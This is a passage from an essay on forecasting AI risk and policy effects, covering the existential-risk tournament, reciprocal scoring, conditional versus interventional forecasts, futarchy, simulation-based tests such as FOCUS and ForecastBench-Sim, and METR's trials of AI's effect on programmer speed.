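An example shows why the figure is so low. The sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a worried participant puts catastrophe at 25%, gives the finding a 35% chance, and would move to 32% if METR found the ability or 21.2% if it didn't. If METR finds it, the gap between the two estimates grows from 24.9 points to 31, because the worried participant's estimate rises by more than the sceptics'. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks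 to about 21 points.

Coherent people expect their own estimates to stay the same on average, so each can expect the gap to close only because the other person will move. That expected movement is the difference between their probabilities for the finding, multiplied by how much the other person's estimate depends on it. The worried participant therefore expects the gap to shrink by

(0.35 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

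where 0.09% is the sceptic's estimate if there is no such finding. The sceptic expects it to shrink by

(0.35 − 0.01) × (32 − 21.2) ≈ 3.7 percentage points.

A crux will close much of the gap only if the two sides disagree sharply about the likely answer and at least one would change its mind a great deal on learning it. Few questions about the years before 2030 met both conditions. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would be left, but the institute did not measure how its questions were related.

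The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts of 20% and 0.12% suggest. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' 0.12% should therefore not be quoted as evidence that AI is safe. But the groups disagreed about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

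### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The tournament's reward for predicting what other participants would say comes from a method described by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. It works like this:

1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two panels that can't communicate.
2. Ask each forecaster to predict the median answer of the other panel.
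3. Pay each forecaster more the closer their answer is to that median.
4. Use the panels' answers as the forecast.

A forecaster who believes the other panel is skilled and hard-working should expect its median to be near the truth, so her best way to match it is to work out the right answer herself.

But panel members can also match each other's forecasts without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. Without thinking, they would say zero. A quick search would suggest 100 million, and careful modelling 500 million. Each of these numbers is an equilibrium, because if all three people give it, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

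The proposed remedy is to include someone like Anna, who always does the work, and to tell Bob and Charlie that the group includes such a person. If they also believe that anyone who does the work will arrive at 500 million, they have to do it too. That belief is reasonable for pandemics, because everyone can consult the same records and models, but much less so for AI catastrophe, where people who worked on the question for weeks ended up with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

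The method can also penalise a forecaster for knowing more than the others. Karger and colleagues answer that a large panel will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this argument only applies to facts that people accept once they see them. A forecaster who is convinced by an unpopular argument that a risk is 20%, but expects the other panel to say 1%, will score best by saying 1%.

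Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Each made ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In one group, they offered $100 to the five people with the best Brier scores. In another, they offered the same prizes to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, they gave the prizes to people drawn at random.

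The people predicting the superforecasters were about as accurate as those competing on Brier scores, with median errors of −0.52 and −0.53 on a standardised scale where lower is better. The group whose prizes were random was less accurate, at −0.34. On a secondary measure, which accounted for each person's whole range of likely values, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

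This shows that predicting skilled forecasters can motivate people about as well as predicting events. The experiment did not fully test two panels predicting each other, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Anyone trying to match them therefore had a target tied to those outcomes, which two panels that predict only each other lack.

In the summer of 2020, researchers asked two panels, with about two dozen skilled forecasters in all, how American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Each forecaster estimated the year's deaths with no new policy, and then with each of 13 options (11 single policies and two combinations) if it were introduced immediately. The difference between the two figures is the forecaster's estimate of how many lives the option would save. The panels ranked the options in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.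 They expected the best option, a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000 lives.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than an outcome

Nobody can observe how many lives each option would have saved, but we can check the forecasts of total deaths. The panels agreed closely about the policies, but they badly underestimated deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Later studies found, as the panels had predicted, that banning large gatherings had little effect. They found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the panels had ranked as the best single policy, though the orders in the exercise were stricter than most real ones.

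Skilled forecasters read the same news and use the same models, so they make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that each forecaster's error is typically about 10 points, and that half of its variance comes from sources that everyone shares. Two panels of 12 would have averages about 3 points apart, but each average would typically be about 7 points from the truth. Adding forecasters would bring the panels closer together but would hardly reduce the error. An outcome doesn't depend on what forecasters have read, so it can reveal a mistake they all made, as the Olympiad result did.

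Agreement between the panels is still informative. If they had ranked the policies in unrelated orders, we would have known before seeing any outcome that at least one ranking was useless. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, therefore propose supplementing ordinary scoring with a measure of how well forecasters predict each other's forecasts.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This doesn't establish that the low estimates are better. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They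 are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may just know each other's views.

### Does the evidence support only one credence?

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) says the most puzzling scientific question about the tournament is why rational forecasters, paid to persuade each other, did not converge. Their disagreement is most puzzling under uniqueness, the philosophical view that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim. If uniqueness is true, people who have shared all their evidence and still say 20% and 0.12% can't both have judged it correctly. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable credence. If they are right, the two groups may both have judged the evidence well.

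In 2005 the philosopher Roger White gave a well-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could then skip the evidence and take a pill that produces one of those beliefs at random, since either would be reasonable. That seems absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both. Much ordinary criticism also seems to assume uniqueness. We apparently need some idea of the figure the evidence supports before we can call a forecast too high.

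The main argument against uniqueness is that nobody has found a rule that picks out the single correct credence. Take the two dozen major technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and ask for the chance that the next one will. A rule proposed by Laplace for people who start in ignorance gives

(0 + 1) / (24 + 2) ≈ 3.8%

Someone else may have started at one in 1,000 and held that view as firmly as if it rested on 1,000 earlier cases. After taking the same 24 cases into account, their answer is 1 / 1,024, or about 0.1%. Both people's estimates obey the axioms of probability.

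A defender of uniqueness can say that one of these starting points is unreasonable even if we can't prove which. That may be true, but it is little help to a critic, who needs to know which forecaster made the mistake. Permissivists can answer the pill argument with Miriam Schoenfield's view. She argues that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that each person has reason to think their own standards lead towards the truth. A juror who takes the pill gives up that guidance. The weakness of this reply is that people with terrible standards can say the same about theirs.

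The two views draw different conclusions from lasting disagreement. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same probabilities and their current credences are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. So people who continue to disagree started from different probabilities, reasoned badly, or did not fully know and trust each other's opinions. Uniqueness rules out different starting points for rational people with the same evidence, which leaves bad reasoning or a failure to share what they know.

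Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants reasoned badly by looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expected the danger to come later would make the same forecasts. Overestimating other people's worry is an error, but it does not show that the worried group's own estimates of the risk were wrong.

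Groups that reason well can also fail to move closer together. Suppose both sides of the adversarial collaboration learned something 100 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't. The sceptics should go from 0.12% to about 11%, and the worried group from 20% to about 96%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 85, although everyone had responded correctly to the same evidence. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would bring both groups below 0.3%. With starting points this far apart, reassuring evidence closes the gap in percentage points much sooner than alarming evidence does.

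If uniqueness is true, each group has to treat the other's opinion as a sign that it may have made a mistake itself. To keep its estimate of 0.12% or 20%, it needs a reason to think that the other group is worse at judging this question. The superforecasters could once have pointed to their record, but the results on the 38 resolved questions have weakened that argument. If permissivism is true, both groups may keep their estimates without accusing anyone of a mistake. But the worried group can then tell a government only that 20% is a reasonable estimate given the evidence, not that it is the only reasonable one, and the sceptics can say no more for 0.12%. Showing that an estimate is reasonable is a weak basis for demanding that other people accept a policy or a risk.

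Permissivism does not protect a starting point from criticism, because the same assumption usually has consequences for other questions. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The 38 resolved questions partly support this, since individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. On the AI questions, however, expecting slow change led to large errors. A sceptic who relies on the assumption for 2100 therefore has to explain why it should hold for AI catastrophe, as it did for the price of hydrogen, when it failed for AI scores in mathematics. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. That assumption has had no comparable test, because it implies little about AI until AI is much more capable than we are.

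## Testing estimates of what a choice would change

A government that accepted one of these estimates, whether 20% or 0.12%, would still need to know how much a particular policy would lower the risk. It might ask forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe if companies pause development and if they don't, then subtract one from the other. Even if both forecasts are perfect, the difference can make a good policy look harmful.

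Suppose the world is either dangerous, because advanced AI is hard to control, or safe. Governments have some evidence about which it is, so they are much more likely to impose a pause if the world is dangerous. A pause halves the risk in both cases.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a pause | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 0.4 | 0.02 |
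| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The overall chance of a pause is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. Dangerous worlds account for 0.24 of that, so someone who learns that a pause has happened should be 77% sure that the world is dangerous. The probability of catastrophe given a pause is then

0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.01 ≈ 16%

If there is no pause, the world is probably safe, with only a 9% chance of being dangerous. The probability of catastrophe is

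0.09 × 0.4 + 0.91 × 0.02 ≈ 5%

Pausing roughly halves the risk of catastrophe in this example, though comparing these figures might suggest that it triples the risk. Imposing a pause doesn't make the world dangerous. If a government imposed one whatever the evidence, the chance of a dangerous world would still be 0.3, and the probability of catastrophe would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 7%. If it ruled out a pause whatever the evidence, the probability would be about 13%.

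The 16% and 5% are conditional forecasts, written P(Y | X), which give the probability of an outcome if we learn that an event occurs. The 7% and 13% are interventional forecasts, written P(Y | do(X)), which give the probability of the outcome if someone causes the event from outside. The two kinds of forecast differ here because a pause protects against danger but is also evidence of it. Interventional forecasts leave out that evidence, as in Pearl's second step, which cuts the links between an antecedent and its usual causes.

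Ordinary scoring rewards the conditional forecast. If we could watch 1,000 worlds in which governments chose to pause, about 157 would end in catastrophe. A forecaster who said 16% each time would be calibrated, while one who said 7% would look too optimistic and get a worse Brier score, even though 7% is the right figure for deciding whether to impose a pause.

### Betting on policies

People already ask forecasters about AI policy in this way. On Metaculus, 11 people forecast whether the United States and China would agree on an AI treaty. They gave it a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. A ban could be a sign that relations were already bad, in which case leaving TikTok alone might do little to make a treaty more likely, even though the second forecast is five times the first.

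A conditional prediction market works like such a pair of questions, except that people bet money and get it back if the condition fails. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using these markets to make government decisions, a system he calls futarchy. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the prices are conditional forecasts, but governments need interventional ones. For example, suppose people bet on whether there would be a nuclear war if President Trump enforced a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the risk of American and Russian forces clashing, but also what the order revealed about Trump's mood and what else he might do in that mood. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection in 2015. Bets on catastrophe after a president ordered an AI pause would have this problem too, because traders would wonder what alarming secret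 test results had prompted the order.

Promising to follow the market does not necessarily solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market on each of two coins. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. If everyone will learn which kind coin B is before the market closes, a contract on it is worth almost $1 even before they find out. If coin B always lands heads, it will be flipped and the contract will pay $1, and if it always lands tails, it won't be flipped and bettors will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this market, people bid coin B far above coin A, although everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads.

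Prices in Bailey's market were correct when it closed because the secret was out by then. In another version, the market closes at an unpredictable time, equally likely to be before or after the secret comes out. A bet on coin B then goes ahead if the market closes first (50%) or if people first learn that the coin always lands heads (29.5%). It pays in 59% of all cases, so a fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents. The market would therefore choose coin B over coin A if it closed early. The loss is trivial with these coins, but if coin B's chance of heads were only 45%, its price would be about 62 cents and the market would still choose it.

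Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are badly biased, but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises when someone makes the decision using information that came out after traders set the prices. He suggests letting people with the decision maker's information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry about later news. If the timing is uncertain, a separate market can run before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

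This would work in the pause example if officials who knew the world was dangerous could trade. Prices would then move to 20% with a pause and 40% without one, which is the right comparison. But for AI policy, the most important information may be a company's unpublished test results, and the company may have good reasons to keep its staff from betting on them.

Hanson also accepts that random decisions solve the problem, since a pause chosen by lottery reveals nothing about danger. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule that rewards honest forecasts by usually picking the option with the best forecast but giving every option some chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes take an option that forecasters consider worse. If a government in the pause example chose the option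 with the worse forecast 2% of the time, it would add about 0.13 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That is a modest increase in exchange for reliable forecasts, but it's hard to imagine a government keeping its promise to follow the lottery when the lottery picked the more dangerous option.

*Proxy Forecasting* suggests asking instead for forecasts of something observable that stands in for each option's consequences, so that the decision maker can always choose the best option. The difficulty is finding a good stand-in. The market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* uses expert opinion. It gives a 17% chance to an effective international moratorium on AI and 33% to an "AI winter", a long slump in AI progress. It will resolve by expert consensus as far as possible, so traders are forecasting what experts will believe about a counterfactual. Like reciprocal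 scoring, this method is only as reliable as the people whose opinions are being predicted.

### Rerunning a simulated history

Intelligence agencies also rely on untested counterfactuals. After a failure, they may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by checking their assumptions, and then train everyone to do so. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. It reports that there was little evidence that such lessons were usually right. Researchers can't rerun a real failure, so the programme tested people on simulations.

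According to Quartz, whose 2020 article is the fullest account of the programme, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year about four simulations:

- Civilization V, a game about building empires, which the computer played against itself
- CritterWorld, in which species spread
- ReconBlindChess, a form of chess in which players can't directly see their opponent's pieces
- PurplePox, an imaginary pandemic

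In one game of Civilization, the Inca became by far the strongest power by turn 500. The forecasters received a report on the game and had to judge whether the Inca would still have become the strongest power if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. They could also run 50 games of their own. Ezra Karger, who later helped to run the existential risk tournament, first used the 300 results from those games, one for each of six players per game, as a base rate. He and his teammates then considered the river, searching players' forums and debating whether a weaker start might help the Inca because rivals would attack somebody else.

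The superforecasters' team scored 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team of members of the public, from the company Raytheon BBN, scored 0.37 above the control group. A third team, from Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the students. If the standard deviation measures the spread among individual forecasters, and that spread is roughly bell-shaped, a forecaster 0.6 above the control group's average would outscore about 73% of that group, and one 0.37 above would outscore about 64%.

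The results show that some people estimate the effects of a change better than others, but not why. The superforecasters had years of practice and good records. Raytheon BBN designed an eight-step method that alternated individual work with discussion, but it also selected its volunteers with tests of intelligence and personality, and they spent 40 hours on the project over two weeks. The volunteers' advantage over the students could come from the method, the selection or both. Knowledge of the subject was not enough to predict well. Epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on PurplePox made their own predictions, which Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, called "way off".

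These figures come from the first round. IARPA now credits FOCUS with helping analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had made a different choice. The researchers don't appear to have published any later accuracy results, so the main evidence for the programme is still a news article.

FOCUS also tested a slightly different question from the one historians ask. To measure the effect of closing schools in PurplePox, the researchers ran the simulation many times with the schools open and many times with them closed, then compared the averages. A historian who asks what would have happened to the Inca in one particular game may want to keep some of the luck from that game, such as a rival's badly timed war. Averaging over new runs discards that luck, so the comparison tests an interventional forecast made at the point of change. The report on the actual game helps with that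 forecast only if it reveals something about the starting position.

### An altered game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a similar test for AI forecasters, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and treasury, and forecasts events from turn 90 to turn 270. For example, it might forecast whether the Komi, who have 19 cities, will have more than 25 by turn 240. The computer then continues the game, and the forecasts resolve at once.

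The researchers tested interventional forecasts by copying the saved game at turn 60, changing one thing and letting the copy continue. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. They scored two of the model's forecasts against the altered game, one made without being told of the change and one made after being told. The difference between the two scores measures how much the information improved the forecast.

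| Change | Average gain, worst to best of nine models |
|---|---|
| Switch to a republic | 0.029 to 0.057 |
| 500 extra gold | 0.013 to 0.062 |

All nine models improved on average. The gains are modest if they are in Brier points, since the same models averaged between 0.220 and 0.313 on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Part of the gain from the gold may come from simple addition. The Komi had 261 gold at turn 60, so a model told that they received another 500 can better estimate their treasury without understanding how money affects the rest of the game. The republic is a better test because its effects are less direct.

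A model might also change its answers merely because a question contains an "if". To check this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. So Opus was responding to the content of the change, but the control doesn't show whether it responded correctly. Opus may have had mistaken ideas about republics, or the altered games may have been harder to predict.

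Lee and colleagues describe the interventions as demonstrations, too few for a proper benchmark. Their human study was only a pilot, in which ten people answered 24 questions and together did no better than spreading guesses evenly over the possible answers. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers propose continuing each altered game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event happened. This would remove much of the luck in a single outcome and could show, for example, that a forecast of 30% should have been 45%.

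### Does the skill carry over?

*The simulation manifesto* (Lustick and Tetlock, 2021) argues that governments planning for rare threats need well-calibrated forecasts of what their policies would do, and that simulations based on social science are the best way to get them. Analysts could use such simulations to replay history with different starting conditions and chance events. But a forecaster who predicts a simulation's results well has learned how the simulation works, which is useful only if the world works in much the same way.

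The psychologist Don Moore, who did not take part in FOCUS, doubted that its results would generalise. His research suggests that people who overcome overconfidence in one subject may remain overconfident in another. The superforecasters had already applied their skill in forecasting world politics to four unfamiliar simulations, which counts against a strong version of this doubt. It is harder to show that skill in simulations transfers to real policies. The imaginary pandemic did not prepare forecasters well enough to prevent large underestimates of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021.

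Lee and colleagues found that, across 30 AI models, accuracy in forecasting Freeciv games had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90, the nearest date, but only 0.17 for turn 210, which could be chance. These correlations also come from ordinary forecasts. A model could forecast both Freeciv and the real economy well by extending trends sensibly, and still be poor at judging what a new law would change.

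Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while a company facing a new AI law can look for loopholes, lobby against it or move abroad. The FOCUS teams could also run 50 games before answering, but there is no similar set of past AI pauses to study. Asking people to predict the output of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress would be closer to the subject, but it would test how well they understand the model, which critics dispute.

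A better test would use real interventions with measurable effects. Researchers could ask the people or AI systems that did best in simulations to predict the results of randomised trials before the results are known. These trials can also test the predictions of the people who take part, as in METR's study of how AI tools affect programmers' speed.

### Programmers and their own speed

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could,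 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The experiment couldn't measure AI's effect on any single task, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. But the coin toss meant that the two groups of tasks differed only by chance, so the difference between their average times estimates the average effect. This estimate is interventional because the coin toss determined which tasks were done with AI, regardless of what the programmer expected. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the table shows the times that people expected with AI and the time that the experiment implies.

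| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19% slower, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The raw difference in times was larger, at 34%, because the random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. The researchers corrected for this using forecasts the programmers had made before the tasks were assigned.

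With only 16 programmers, the estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged the benefit, because even a 2% slowdown would mean they had overestimated it by 22 percentage points. The economists and machine-learning experts, whom the researchers paid for accuracy, were even further off.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI and 0.59 when they didn't. But they were wrong about how much AI would change those times. They had learned from experience how long tasks took, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken with the opposite choice about AI. People who have run a company or a government department for years may likewise have excellent judgement about what will happen without knowing how much of it is due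 to their own choices.

### Why the trial became harder to repeat

The 19% slowdown does not describe today's tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to smaller or less familiar projects, and that better AI could soon reverse it. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that AI cut the returning programmers' times by 18% and the new programmers' times by 4%. The ranges for both estimates include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

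The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks in case the coin toss meant doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

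Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 60 minutes on four of them and five minutes on each of the other six, for a total saving of 27%. If she leaves three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, it will show a saving of only 13%, even if a fair coin decides which of the remaining tasks she does with AI. Randomising makes the comparison fair only for the tasks people submit.

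Programmers also began running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Some programmers finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning tasks itself. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more enthusiasts might refuse to take part.

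Other evidence suggests that AI now speeds up programming, although the size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, a method that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own speed. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, they found that programmers produced 30% more code but companies did not complete significantly more software. Code review had become the bottleneck, taking 10.5 days on average instead of 7. The gain at a leading AI company may be much larger. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good as before, AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's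 researchers, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

People's own estimates also depend on what researchers ask. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. The answers differ partly because the questions involve different comparisons. A researcher might use AI to build a chart tool in an hour that would otherwise take two days. If she would have skipped the tool without AI, the time saved overstates what AI added.

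METR found reasons to distrust even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It advises AI companies that run such surveys to ask about value, and to ask managers or people who study productivity. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much faster AI makes researchers, and companies often estimate this by asking the researchers themselves.

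### Forecasts whose condition failed

Most conditional forecasts about policy are never scored, because governments don't adopt the policy. Two forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of an AI treaty at 1% if the United States passed a law forcing TikTok's sale or a ban, and at 5% if it left TikTok alone. The law passed and there was no treaty, so Metaculus resolved the first forecast and annulled the second. Annulling it was right, because the absence of a treaty after the law is no evidence of what would have happened without the law.

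Conditional forecasts are annulled when the condition isn't met, so forecasters have little reason to take unlikely conditions seriously. If a policy has a 10% chance of adoption, reporting a probability 30 percentage points away from what they believe worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009. Scoring therefore provides the weakest test of the boldest claims about AI policy, such as claims about what a worldwide ban would achieve.

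Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they project how an epidemic will unfold at different levels of vaccination. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide the gap between a projection and what happened into two parts. Scenario deviation is the part that arises because conditions differed from those the forecaster assumed. Model error is the part that would remain if conditions had matched those assumptions, and it is the part that shows whether to trust the forecaster's reasoning.

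Take a warning that criminals will carry out 100 serious AI-assisted attacks next year if governments require no new safeguards. Governments require the safeguards, and there are 30 attacks. If N is the number there would have been without the safeguards, the gap is

100 − 30 = (100 − N) + (N − 30)

where 100 − N is model error and N − 30 is scenario deviation. If N was 90, the warning was nearly right and the safeguards prevented 60 attacks. If N was 35, the warning was badly exaggerated and the safeguards prevented only five. The record of 30 attacks is the same in both cases.

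The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose a more relaxed forecaster had predicted 30 attacks without safeguards, and N was 90. The forecast matches the record, but only because governments ignored it and adopted safeguards. Howerton and Lessler call this getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

They describe three ways to estimate model error:

1. Grade only the projections whose assumptions came close to what happened.
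2. Run the forecaster's model again with the conditions that actually occurred, measure its errors in many places, and use the pattern to estimate its errors under the original assumptions.
3. Use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under the original assumptions, and compare the projections with that.

Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, so they knew the right answers. Grading only the close projections gave biased results, because even small differences in vaccination mattered. The other two methods did better. Howerton and Lessler usually prefer the third, because it can draw on established ways of estimating causes from data.

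Claims about AI can rarely be tested by comparing many separate places. American states with different AI laws might provide some variation, but an attacker in one state can strike another, and a company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Rerunning the forecaster's model is more practical. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that nobody slows AI down. If governments impose a six-month delay, the group could enter that delay into the August version of its model and compare the new output with events. Outsiders should do this, or at least watch, because the group would know the outcome and might be tempted to adjust the model. A good match would support the model's accuracy under a six-month delay. It would be weaker support for the original forecast, which assumed no slowdown, because a model can be accurate under the conditions that occurred and wrong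 under others.

Forecasters can make conditional forecasts easier to grade by stating the conditions in measurable terms. "If companies behave responsibly" is hard to grade, while "if the three largest companies each delay their next model by 0, 3 or 6 months" lets graders compare the actual delay with the scenarios. Howerton and Lessler also recommend publishing the grading plan with the scenarios, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method later.

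### Warnings that people acted on

A warning is a forecast of what will happen if people don't act, and it often leads them to act. Researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome performative, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of voters responding to election forecasts. When a disaster doesn't happen, people who warned of it can say the warning worked, and critics can say there was never any danger.

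Before 2000, people feared that the millennium bug would make computers fail on 1 January because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong, and people then argued about whether the repairs had been necessary. Countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. But those countries used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired, so their results don't show what would have happened if nobody had acted. Comparing countries still gives better evidence than knowing only that little went wrong, and the evidence would be stronger if someone had tracked which systems each country left unrepaired.

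Someone who claims that a warning worked should be able to show that it changed what people did and that the change could have prevented the harm. If companies had planned the safeguards before the warning, it deserves little credit. If they ignored the warning and the harm didn't occur, we can score it as an ordinary forecast, because it predicted what would happen if nobody acted.

We may learn very little from whether an AI catastrophe happens. If governments pause in the earlier example and no catastrophe follows, the probability that the world was dangerous falls only from 77% to 73%, because even a dangerous world would probably have survived with a pause. If we also assume that pausing never causes a catastrophe, the chance that this pause prevented one is about 19%. Critics who later called the pause unnecessary would therefore probably be right, even though it had halved the risk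 and was a sound decision.
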